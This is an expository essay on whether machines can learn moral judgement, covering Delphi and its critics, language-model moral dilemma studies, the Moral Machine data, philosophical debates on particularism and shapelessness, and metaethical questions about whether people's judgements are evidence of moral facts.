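*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), argues that training systems on moral judgements is misconceived, partly because many of the labels aren't about morality. For example, Delphi answered "it's bad" about drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health. It answered "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee both if you are pregnant and if you are Mormon, although the first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule.

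Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral and social norms, citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between the two. But people can treat two things differently without being able to define the difference. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested Delphi on 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had given such behaviour an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi classified 11 of the 16 as wrong. A model of people's moral judgements should predict that they don't consider such behaviour immoral.

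Delphi's training labels mix "unhealthy", "rude" and "wrong". This is a problem of construct validity, like the one with satisfaction scores. Delphi's high accuracy on held-out items doesn't rule it out, because the labels on those items contain the same mixture.

Talat and colleagues also object that a few words can't stand in for a situation. The answer to "should I do my homework?" may depend on whether the person is asking about her wishes, her goals or the rules. In an experiment they cite, people made different choices when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. Jiang and colleagues can reply that Delphi adjusts when users add context, as it did with the bears. But users have to know which details matter, and that is a large part of moral judgement. In their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues list moving beyond short snippets as an open problem.

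The sharpest disagreement is about whether Delphi merely describes people's opinions. Its makers say it does, and that they don't endorse its verdicts. Talat and colleagues reply that providing moral judgements is normative whatever the makers intend, because calling something wrong is a claim about how people ought to act. They add that a model trained on average opinion will tend to treat the average as correct. A model trained on opinion in parts of Europe, for instance, could learn the majority's prejudice against Roma people.

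Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without recommending them. They say it would take further arguments to show that anyone should follow the opinions Delphi predicts, and that they offer none. They are right that further arguments are needed, but the comparison makes Delphi look better than it was. A survey reports how many people in a country hold an opinion, whereas Delphi's output was "it's wrong", with no mention of who thinks so or how many disagree. An output such as "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would avoid most of this problem, and the researchers mention predicting a spread of opinions as a possible next step.

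According to Fraser and colleagues, an early version of Delphi responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later one with "it's acceptable". Americans didn't change their minds in the few months between the two versions. About 59% of them thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal, so neither answer describes what Americans believe well.

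### Which principles did Delphi follow?

Delphi's makers gave the original model no general principles, but if it can judge new cases, it may have learned some. Fraser and colleagues looked for such principles using questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They worded each statement as several different prompts and scored the outputs.

On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to religious ideas and least to the community. On another, they put care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. A third measures agreement with two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but with no statement that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good.

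This is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Americans, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the views of the people who labelled its data. This is plausible, but nobody had recorded the labellers' politics. The researchers inferred them from studies showing that workers on Mechanical Turk, the website where the labelling took place, lean left.

The principles predicted Delphi's verdicts on particular cases less well. In the trolley problem, a runaway streetcar will kill five workers unless someone pulls a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one. Delphi had rejected every statement in favour of harming one person to help others, so the researchers expected it to reject pulling the switch. Instead, it output "it's ok" for pulling the switch, but "it's not ok" when the only way to stop the streetcar was to push a large man off a bridge. Many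 people respond the same way, so Delphi may have matched human judgement better than a consistent principle would have.

In another case, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People who care mainly about harm and personal freedom usually don't consider this immoral, since it hurts nobody. Delphi classified it as wrong, along with four other harmless but disgusting acts.

Delphi's scores also depended on how the statements were worded. It initially agreed with every statement in the questionnaire about care, fairness and loyalty, so the researchers had to measure how firmly it rejected mild versions of the opposite. It scored 10 out of 10 on whether following scripture makes an act right, but 3.5 on whether following religious tradition does. The scores therefore roughly summarise many separate associations, and it would be a mistake to think Delphi applies the principles that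 the questionnaires are named after.

### How well do newer models match people?

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi, which scored 92.8%, with general-purpose language models. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 60.2% with no examples and 82.8% with thirty. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% with none. The researchers concluded that models need explicit moral teaching. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because Delphi had seen more than a million examples of how this data set labels things. The 60.2% score also measures how often answers matched the original labels, while the 82.8% and 92.8% scores measure how often answers were plausible. These models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do much better on the same questions.

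Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 language models on much harder questions, using dilemmas in which someone must decide whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas and sorted each dilemma by whether most people would break the rule, most would keep it, or opinion was fairly evenly split. They sorted the models' answers in the same way.

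The closest-matching model from each of six developers agreed with people on 35% to 65% of the 20 dilemmas. Random guessing would give about 33%. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%, a difference of only three answers.

These figures don't show that newer models are worse than Delphi. Delphi's data included many cases chosen because people agree about them, while these dilemmas are difficult by design. Most of the models' answers also strongly favoured keeping the rule, so they would differ from people's answers wherever opinion was split. The researchers asked the models what they would do, not what people would say. A model that could predict human opinion accurately could still answer differently because its developer trained it to be cautious.

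### What changes a verdict?

Sauter and Schirmer were mainly interested in how models respond to context. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with family or friends. For each variation they measured

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

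Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

People shifted too, but the change to family or friends had the largest effect on them (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and the explicit benefits (8.3). On average, the order was reversed for the models. This might be expected, since they were trained on many arguments about consequences and have no personal relationships like those with family or friends.

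The researchers also checked whether the dilemmas that changed people's judgements also changed the models'. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts resembled theirs fairly closely, with correlations of 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people more often, but its shifts in the family dilemmas barely correlated with theirs (0.09). With so few dilemmas, most of these correlations are too weak to rule out chance, but they are still a reason not to infer from a model's verdicts that it responds to the same considerations as people do. Two people can both think it wrong to kill the gang's leader, one because killing is always wrong and the other because the hostages are strangers, but they would disagree if the hostages were their own children.

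It isn't obvious that models should copy people here. The number of lives at stake seems relevant to whether killing is justified, but a more vivid description of the same suffering arguably isn't. Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to adjust a model's internal activity so that context affects its verdicts more strongly or more weakly. Someone who uses this method has to decide how much each kind of context ought to matter, and they won't be able to settle that by surveying how much it matters to people.

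### Forty million decisions about a car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, the Moral Machine, that asked millions of people about one kind of dilemma, whereas Delphi learned from loosely worded verdicts on almost anything. In each dilemma, a self-driving car is about to crash and must kill one of two groups, and the user chooses which. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The groups could contain twenty kinds of character, including girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs. The dilemmas also varied in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

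The narrow question makes it much easier to see what a model has learned. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, took the 15 million decisions that involved only pedestrians and tried to explain them with a simple model. In this model, each group has a value:

*v* = sum of the characters' values + sum of the principles that apply

One principle penalised a group that the car could save only by swerving, and the other penalised a group that was crossing illegally. The researchers calculated the probability of saving each group from the two groups' values, with the noisy-choice formula that economists use to infer preferences, setting *β* to 1. They estimated all the values and penalties from the data.

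They also trained a neural network on the same decisions. It had over three thousand parameters, compared with the simple model's 22, and could combine the facts about a dilemma in any way that improved its predictions. The network correctly predicted about 76.8% of held-out decisions, and the simple model about 75.6%. This small gap meant that people's choices followed some patterns the simple model had missed, but nobody could tell what those patterns were by looking at the network's parameters.

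### Mistakes worth studying

Scientists usually improve a model by looking at its largest errors. With a huge data set, this works badly. Let *f* be the true share of people who would make a certain choice in a dilemma, *g* the simple model's prediction and *y* the result in the data, which differs from *f* by random noise with variance σ². Then the average squared error is

E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

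Only the first term on the right comes from the model. Among millions of different dilemmas, some will have very unusual results by chance, and those will top the list of errors.

The largest error in the Moral Machine data concerned a car heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The simple model predicted that about 12% of users would let the people die. In the data, 99.4% of 649 users did. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in those the figure was between 11% and 26%. The odd result was therefore almost certainly an error in the data, and changing the model to fit it would have made the model worse. (Ordinary chance couldn't produce such a result with 649 people, so the website may have displayed or recorded that dilemma wrongly.)

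The researchers therefore compared the simple model with the neural network instead of with the data. The network learns from all the similar dilemmas at once, so it smooths out most of the noise. In the dilemma with the cats it predicted 17%, close to the simple model's prediction, so there was nothing to explain. Where the two models disagree, the simple model has probably missed something predictable in people's choices. The researchers call the method scientific regret minimization, because it penalises a model only for errors it could have avoided. It works when the network's own errors are smaller than the noise, which requires a lot of data.

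The two models' predictions differed most when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70% of users would let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The simple model was wrong because it added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers responded by adding a principle that people come before animals, whatever else is true of the dilemma. Giving every person a higher value instead would also have exaggerated how much users prefer saving three people to saving two.

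The next group of errors suggested a principle of favouring the young over the old. This contrast and the previous one were among six that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into their dilemmas without telling users, so the researchers added the other four: more lives against fewer, women against men, fit against fat, and high against low social status. Recovering part of a design already known to other scientists is a good sign that the method works, though it isn't a discovery about morality. In later rounds the researchers added principles that the designers hadn't built in, such as special treatment for pregnant women and doctors, and combinations of two or three principles.

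| Model | Accuracy on held-out decisions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Characters' values only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Both, after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

After four rounds the simple model predicted as well as the network, and each of its parts had a meaning that people could understand and dispute. The researchers used the network to choose which dilemmas to read, but they identified the principles themselves by working out what the errors had in common.

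### New findings about moral judgement

A search through so many dilemmas can turn up patterns that are just coincidences, so the researchers tested three of their findings on new participants and published their predictions in advance.

The website's users didn't apply the rule about people and animals to criminals. In the new experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. They saved the criminal 11 to 28% less often than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons. The website's users had also given criminals a low value, but that wasn't enough to explain their choices, and they seemed to act as if a criminal didn't fully count as a person.

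Another finding concerned children who cross illegally. Suppose people choose whether to save a girl or an old woman, and then choose again with another woman added to each side. The simple model predicts that the extra women cancel out. They did in the data, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. Adding the woman then made people less willing to save that side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people, like many courts, excuse children who break the law because children don't know better, but don't excuse a group that includes an adult. The new experiment mostly confirmed this. They found significant differences in three of the four cases where they expected one and in one of the eight where they didn't.

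The last finding was about dilemmas with no crossing signal, where nobody knows whether the pedestrians are breaking the law. When the car was heading for people users tended to favour, such as women or athletes, users treated them as halfway between legal and illegal pedestrians, but they treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this held up. The researchers tentatively suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save.

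This is the clearest case so far of machine learning revealing something new about moral judgement. Nobody had told the network that an accompanying adult changes how people judge a child's jaywalking, and it would have been hard to think of testing for it. But the three findings differ a good deal as guides to what is right. Many people would, on reflection, defend excusing children. Hardly anyone would defend giving athletes the benefit of the doubt but not large people, and the treatment of criminals is open to argument. The network learned all these patterns in the same way, from the same kind of data, and leaving out the prejudices would have made its predictions less accurate.

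## Is there a pattern in moral judgements for a machine to find?

The network in the self-driving car study found its patterns in fairly plain facts, such as who was in the road and whether they were crossing legally. Some philosophers doubt that morality in general works like this. They think wrong acts may have nothing in common except being wrong. If so, a machine that received only non-moral descriptions of acts could memorise verdicts on millions of cases and still have no way to judge a new one.

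### Shapelessness

Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) defines it as the claim that the actions a moral concept correctly applies to share no natural (that is, non-moral) feature. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget to invite a friend to a party, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. It is hard to say what the first three share and the fourth lacks without using the word "cruel".

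The idea goes back to John McDowell, whose argument is examined in detail in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. But this guarantees only that we could, in principle, list all the cruel acts in non-moral terms. However long the list, someone who doesn't already understand cruelty may be unable to see what the acts have in common, and so be unable to "go on to new cases". Similarly, a model trained on the list could reproduce it perfectly and then fail a held-out test.

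McDowell said only that this might be so, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weaker one, we can't learn what cruel acts share from the meaning of "cruel", though we might still discover it, as chemists discovered what samples of water share. On the stronger one, there is nothing to discover. Only the stronger version is a problem for machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers probably can't settle whether it is true by reflection on moral concepts alone, which is a good reason to see what machines can learn.

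### Reasons that change sides

Shapelessness is closely linked to particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a view of reasons he calls holism. A remark's humour may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason to withhold it at a funeral. In an example from *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, we should usually return what we borrow, but not if we learn that the lender stole it. For a particularist, moral principles are "at best crutches", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* puts it, and may even lead us into error.

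Tsu explains the link to shapelessness. If all wrong acts shared some non-moral feature, then "acts with this feature are wrong" would be a true principle. Someone who thinks that no principle connects the non-moral facts to the moral ones must therefore deny that there is such a feature. (Dancy doesn't accept this as a definition of particularism.)

Holism alone doesn't rule out principles, however. Let *F* be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let *S* be 1 at a funeral and 0 elsewhere. With invented numbers, the strength of the reason to make the remark could be

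reason = *F* − 2*FS*

Being funny adds 1 at a party and subtracts 1 at a funeral. Its sign changes, but according to a rule that a neural network could easily learn from examples. Researchers studying the self-driving car dilemmas also improved their simple model by adding terms for combinations of two or three principles. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy must also claim that no finite set of such terms would be enough. He replies that if reasons behave as holism says, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". But whether the fit would be an accident depends on why the reasons vary, and the variation could have a good explanation, such as the mourners' feelings.

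### Learning from finitely many examples

We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to acts we have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that we couldn't do this unless the examples had something in common that we had picked up on.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern in moral judgements may be enormously complex, and that it may consist of alternative features rather than a single shared one. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that games have no single common feature. Chess may resemble tennis in one way, and tennis may resemble a children's ball game in another. But perhaps every game has feature *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count that as a pattern too.

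They also point out how closely our verdicts follow non-moral information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back if we later learn that many more people died as a result. They think it would be incredible if we applied the same word so consistently to acts that followed no non-moral pattern.

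Tsu claims that this argument fails to refute the view that morality is shapeless, but doesn't try to prove that view. One reply, which Tsu takes from Jay Garfield, is that nobody has ever stated the pattern, and that if it is too complex to state, we need an explanation of how people with limited minds could learn it. Another draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins. This suggests that we learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. We may also learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as that birds fly. And people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry.

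These replies may show that we can learn a word without finding a feature common to everything it describes, but they give less support to the view that a machine couldn't learn morality. Neural networks regularly learn patterns that nobody can state, so complexity is not much of an obstacle. A program can measure how closely an animal resembles a robin and treat penguins as an exception. It can also identify every piece of jade with a list of two minerals. Tsu considers such lists trivial, since nobody would be impressed by the principle that wrong acts are all either stealing or killing. This objection is fair if the list only names acts we have already judged, but a list that also sorted new acts correctly would be what a machine needs.

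Tsu's most serious reply, inspired by McDowell, is that the pattern may be in how we respond to acts. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance many times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not understand what was pious about it. On this view, pious acts belong together because of how people who share a "form of life" respond to them. Graff (2024) uses the same idea to argue that systems that learn morality from examples are likely to generalise in undesirable ways, because they don't share our form of life. Delphi's sudden objection to practising the drums at 12:30 looks like an example. However, a language model learns from an enormous written record of what people find rude, funny or pious, which gives it far more evidence than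 the foreigner has.

Väyrynen thinks philosophers have exaggerated how much it matters if nobody can say what cruel acts, for example, have in common without using the word "cruel". We seem unable to define "painful", "red" or even "horse" in other terms. Yet we don't conclude that horses have nothing in common, and computers can recognise them in photographs. So our failure to define a word in other terms is only weak evidence that a machine couldn't learn to apply it.

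### Skill without rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that moral knowledge is mainly a skill, one that doesn't consist of rules. One of his illustrations is a small network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. The picture activates 4,096 input cells, each connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, which connect to five output cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network gives the right answers, without anyone telling it that happy people's mouths turn up. Churchland believes that people learn to recognise meanness or see trouble coming in much the same way, and that a person's moral wisdom consists in the strengths of the connections in her brain.

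Dancy has suggested that neural networks could explain how we learn right from wrong without principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he argues that we can acquire moral concepts from examples without relying on similarities that a particularist must reject. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini trained small networks on moral cases and came to doubt that such networks support Dancy's view.

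In a later experiment, Guarini used a network with 24 units in its middle layer and a memory of what it had already processed. The network received each case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and then a motive or a consequence. Each case involved either killing or allowing to die, and there were six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 others.

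Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared this to a pregnancy that results from rape. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to escape such a burden, but impermissible to kill someone to escape it. The network's classifications followed the same pattern in all 66 of its test cases of these two kinds.

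Guarini then examined the activity in the middle layer, treating each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the dimension on which the cases differed most, killing and revenge moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escape from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. "Jill kills Jack" came out as impermissible on its own, and escaping a burden came out as permissible when Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless filler. When killing and escaping a burden occurred together, each still seemed to move the case in its own direction. The final output for that case was "impermissible", but in the middle layer it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

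Guarini concludes that the network had learned what he calls contributory standards, which specify whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much. This is evidence against the idea that killing to escape a burden is an indivisible whole whose parts have no moral weight of their own. But Dancy holds the more moderate view that a feature can count for or against an act by default, though the context may reverse this.

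Guarini argues against that view with cases instead of a network. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. In one version they have to kill him, in another they have to wound him badly, and in a third they only have to ask him to try a little harder. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him to move. Guarini argues that we couldn't explain this if saving everyone's lives meant that killing no longer counted against the act. It is more plausible that killing still counts against the act but the lives saved outweigh it. This is a good argument about killing, but it doesn't show that other features, such as being funny, never count for an act in one case and against it in another.

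The network doesn't show this either, since Guarini supplied the labels. If some of the labels had followed the rule about jokes at funerals, a similar network could have learned that rule too. Guarini also supplied phrases that already stated what mattered in each case. Much of the skill that Churchland describes lies in noticing that a burden is imposed or that someone is acting out of revenge, which the network never had to do.

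In an earlier paper, Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough for people to use in their reasoning. A standard that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes would be useless to us, but a computer might be able to follow it. Churchland may therefore be right that no usable set of rules captures what a wise person knows, even if a trained network amounts to a very long rule. Some opponents of particularism argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations interacted in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that even wise people can go wrong in circumstances completely new to them.

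### Taking out the moral words

Delphi gave the right verdict on most of the new situations its makers wrote, and today's much stronger models can probably do better. This accuracy would be strong evidence against shapelessness if the situations were described in neutral terms, but they usually aren't.

The sentence "Tom betrayed Anna" already makes most of the moral judgement, because "betrayed" is a thick concept. "Anna told Tom where she was living, and Tom told her former husband" could describe the same act in neutral terms. McDowell could accept that a machine can learn that betrayals are usually wrong, because his claim is about whether it could identify betrayals from neutral descriptions. Whether Tom betrayed Anna may depend on whether her former husband was violent, whether their child was in hospital that night, and what she had asked Tom to keep secret.

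A fair test would describe only what people did, said and believed, and what happened as a result, without words such as "betray", "bully" and "innocent". It would also include kinds of wrongdoing missing from the model's moral training examples. Neither Delphi's tests nor Guarini's met these conditions.

The study of self-driving cars comes closer. It described its dilemmas in fairly neutral terms, apart from "criminal" and the information about who was crossing illegally, and the network still predicted about 77% of people's decisions. No model could have predicted all of them, since people often disagreed. At least in this narrow area, then, moral judgements follow a pattern that we can describe in largely non-moral terms. But the designers built every dilemma from the same short list of characters and circumstances, so nobody in the road could turn out to be a surgeon on her way to save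 ten people, or the driver's kidnapper. Particularists think moral principles fail because of unexpected details like these.

If a model passed a much broader test, there would have to be a pattern connecting neutral descriptions with moral verdicts, because the model's calculations would be one. A follower of McDowell could reply that the model had learned our moral concepts from its training text and was predicting our responses. That may be right, but it would still mean that a machine can predict our verdicts on new cases. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might be too weak or the descriptions might have left out something important.

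### Moral categories inside language models

Researchers can also look for moral patterns in a model's internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

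The researchers used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave the models about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, along with others about mere social conventions. They then calculated a direction for each foundation:

*v* = average activity for scenarios about care − average activity for the other scenarios

To test these directions, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation, and measured how far the activity for each post pointed along *v*. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, the labelled posts scored higher on average than a baseline for social conventions. The differences ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two sets of scores overlapped a good deal. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then even with the largest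 difference, a post about the foundation would score higher than one from the baseline only about 69% of the time. The researchers reported each result for whichever layer of the network separated the posts best.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the direction *v* affects a model's answers by adding some of it to the model's activity while the model filled in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations, the model's endorsement of the foundation rose steadily as they added more of *v* and fell when they subtracted it. This is good evidence that the directions help to produce the answers.

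Yu and colleagues conclude that a moral structure with several distinct parts can emerge from the statistics of language alone. Their results for base models suggest that the categories exist in a model before developers train it to follow instructions. The evidence that morality itself has several parts is weaker, because they sorted the scenarios into five groups before calculating five directions. The same method would probably find separate directions for football and cooking.

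The study also has little bearing on shapelessness, which is about what separates wrong acts from acceptable ones. Its categories distinguish kinds of moral concern, so a post that praises someone's loyalty and a post that condemns someone's disloyalty are both about loyalty. Reddit posts also contain many moral words, and the direction for loyalty may partly reflect words like "traitor".

### Judgements and facts

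These experiments all look for patterns in people's judgements or in the words people use to express them. But shapelessness, as Tsu and Väyrynen define it, is about the acts that moral words *correctly* apply to, and Väyrynen points out that people can understand a word and still be wrong about what it applies to.

The moral facts could therefore have a simple pattern even if a machine found none in our judgements. If utilitarianism is true, every right act shares a non-moral feature, that of producing at least as much happiness as any alternative. People's verdicts on trolley problems don't fit that principle well, but a utilitarian can say that some of those verdicts are mistaken.

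Our judgements could also have a pattern that the facts lack. Jackson, Pettit and Smith assume that we are generally competent with moral words, and so mostly apply them correctly to new cases. Without that assumption, our consistency shows only that we have consistent habits. In a society where everyone learns as a child that it is wrong for a woman to travel alone, people could apply this rule to every new journey without hesitation, and a model trained on their verdicts could predict the next one almost perfectly from the passenger list. The pattern would be real, short and easy to state in non-moral terms, even though there might be nothing wrong with any of the journeys.

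## Is the fact that people judge something wrong evidence that it is wrong?

Ines thinks it is wrong to design a feed that keeps people awake. Suppose 90% of people agree with her, and a model predicted that they would. We would learn a lot about what people think, but perhaps nothing about whether the designers are doing wrong. Agreement can be even higher when the judgment is mistaken, as in a society where everyone condemns women who travel alone.

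### What Hume and Moore ruled out

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality repeatedly moved from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. The inference "90% of people think such feeds are wrong, so they are wrong" makes the same unexplained move. Adding the premise that whatever 90% of people think is wrong is wrong would make the inference valid, but no survey of opinion could establish that premise.

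If "wrong" just meant "condemned by most people", a survey could establish what is wrong. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). His test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains, is to turn the definition into a question. Anyone who wonders whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word. But someone can understand both "pleasant" and "good" and still wonder whether a pleasant thing is good. Moore took such open questions to show that goodness isn't pleasure or any other natural property, meaning roughly one that scientists could study. "Condemned by most people" also fails the test as a definition of "wrong", since it makes sense to ask whether the majority is mistaken.

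Most philosophers now think Moore's open question argument refutes, at most, claims about what moral words mean. People who knew no chemistry could wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness could also be a natural property, even if nobody could discover which one by thinking about the word "good". According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), the most influential attempts to rescue Moore's argument focus on the role of moral concepts in deliberation. For example, a designer who learns that most people condemn her feed can still ask whether to build it, but if she concludes that building it would be wrong, she seems to have already answered that question.

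Neither Hume nor Moore showed that people's moral judgments can't be evidence, because evidence for a conclusion doesn't have to entail it, let alone mean the same thing. People's judgment that the feed is wrong is evidence that it is wrong if they are more likely to judge it wrong when it is than when it isn't.

Nobody can check moral judgments against a list of moral facts in the way that doctors can check a test for a disease against which patients turn out to have it. Whether the judgments are evidence therefore depends on what, if anything, connects them to the facts, and the main positions in metaethics differ widely on that.

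### What could connect verdicts to moral facts?

A perfect model of moral judgement could predict what any person would say about any act, even after that person heard new facts and arguments.

Moral realists believe that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks about them. Naturalists are realists who think these are natural facts, which we can investigate much as scientists investigate other things. Railton (1986) argues in *Moral realism* that facts about what is right can help explain what people believe and do. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, also appeals to the causal and explanatory roles of moral facts. In Sturgeon's best-known example, Hitler's evil character explains what he did, and what he did explains why we think he was evil. If this is right, people's moral judgments can be evidence of wrongness, much as a smoke alarm going off is evidence of smoke.

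Gilbert Harman thought we can explain people's moral beliefs by their psychology, without mentioning moral facts. Naturalists reply that some of the things this psychology responds to are moral facts. For example, David Copp holds that to be good just is to promote social cooperation. If evolution has inclined us to approve of whatever promotes cooperation, then on Copp's view we approve of those things because they are good.

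For a naturalist, a perfect model of people's moral judgments would show which features of an act people respond to, but not which of those features make it wrong. To learn that, researchers would also need data on how acts affect people. Richard Boyd thought that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to sustain one another, rather like Bishop's networks. On his view, data on how those things interact would bear directly on ethics. Critics such as Derek Parfit object that we can learn from natural facts how the world is, but not what matters. Copp's account shows why this objection persists, because a society might cooperate very efficiently while treating some of its members appallingly, and we would still want to ask whether the practices that made it efficient were good.

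Non-naturalist realists agree that there are moral facts, but deny that these are natural facts or that they cause anything. They usually say that we know moral facts by intuition or reflection. On this view, a perfect model could predict every verdict from people's brains and upbringing, without including moral facts. The verdicts could still be evidence, though. Numbers don't cause anything either, but if thirty students separately work out that 17 × 23 is 391, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right, because their method is reliable. A non-naturalist has to believe that reflection is also a reliable method in ethics. The model could show which verdicts survive careful reflection, but not whether reflection leads to the truth.

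On other views, what is right depends on human responses. A simple relativist might say that an act is wrong in a society if most of its members condemn it, in which case a survey would settle the question. Constructivism, a more careful version, bases what is right on the judgements a person would hold in reflective equilibrium, after making all her judgements consistent with one another and with the facts. On this view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that opinion on reflection.

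If constructivism were true, a perfect model could predict what Ines has reason to do by predicting where her reflection would end. But she might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she read the arguments. The model would correctly predict each conclusion, and somebody would still have to decide which kind of reflection counts. Two people might also reflect equally well and never agree.

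Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is mainly expressing disapproval of it, rather than describing it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that some expressivists, called quasi-realists, allow moral statements to be true in a minimal sense. In this sense, saying it is true that stealing is wrong does little more than repeat that stealing is wrong. A perfect model could predict everyone's attitudes without showing which of them we should share. An expressivist can still treat Ines's disapproval as a reason to disapprove, but this means trusting her moral sense, and that trust is another attitude that the data alone can't justify.

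Error theorists believe that moral statements claim to describe objective moral facts, and that because there are none, the statements are false. Someone who is certain of this gives the wrongness of the feed a probability of zero, and people's judgments can't raise that probability, whatever the likelihood ratio. On this view, a perfect model of people's moral judgments would be a model of a mistake that everyone makes. It might still be useful, because an error theorist can, as Lu points out, assess moral practices by their effects, such as whether they stabilise a society.

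### Would evolution have led us to the moral truth?

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument that realists can't explain the connection. She first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to go ahead left few descendants, while those that protected their children and returned favours left more. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's children, women might not hold it against them, and our considered moral opinions would probably be very different. Street admits that the details are speculative but thinks the outline is secure.

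A realist must then say how this influence is related to the moral facts. One option is that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. On this view, most of our moral judgements are probably false.

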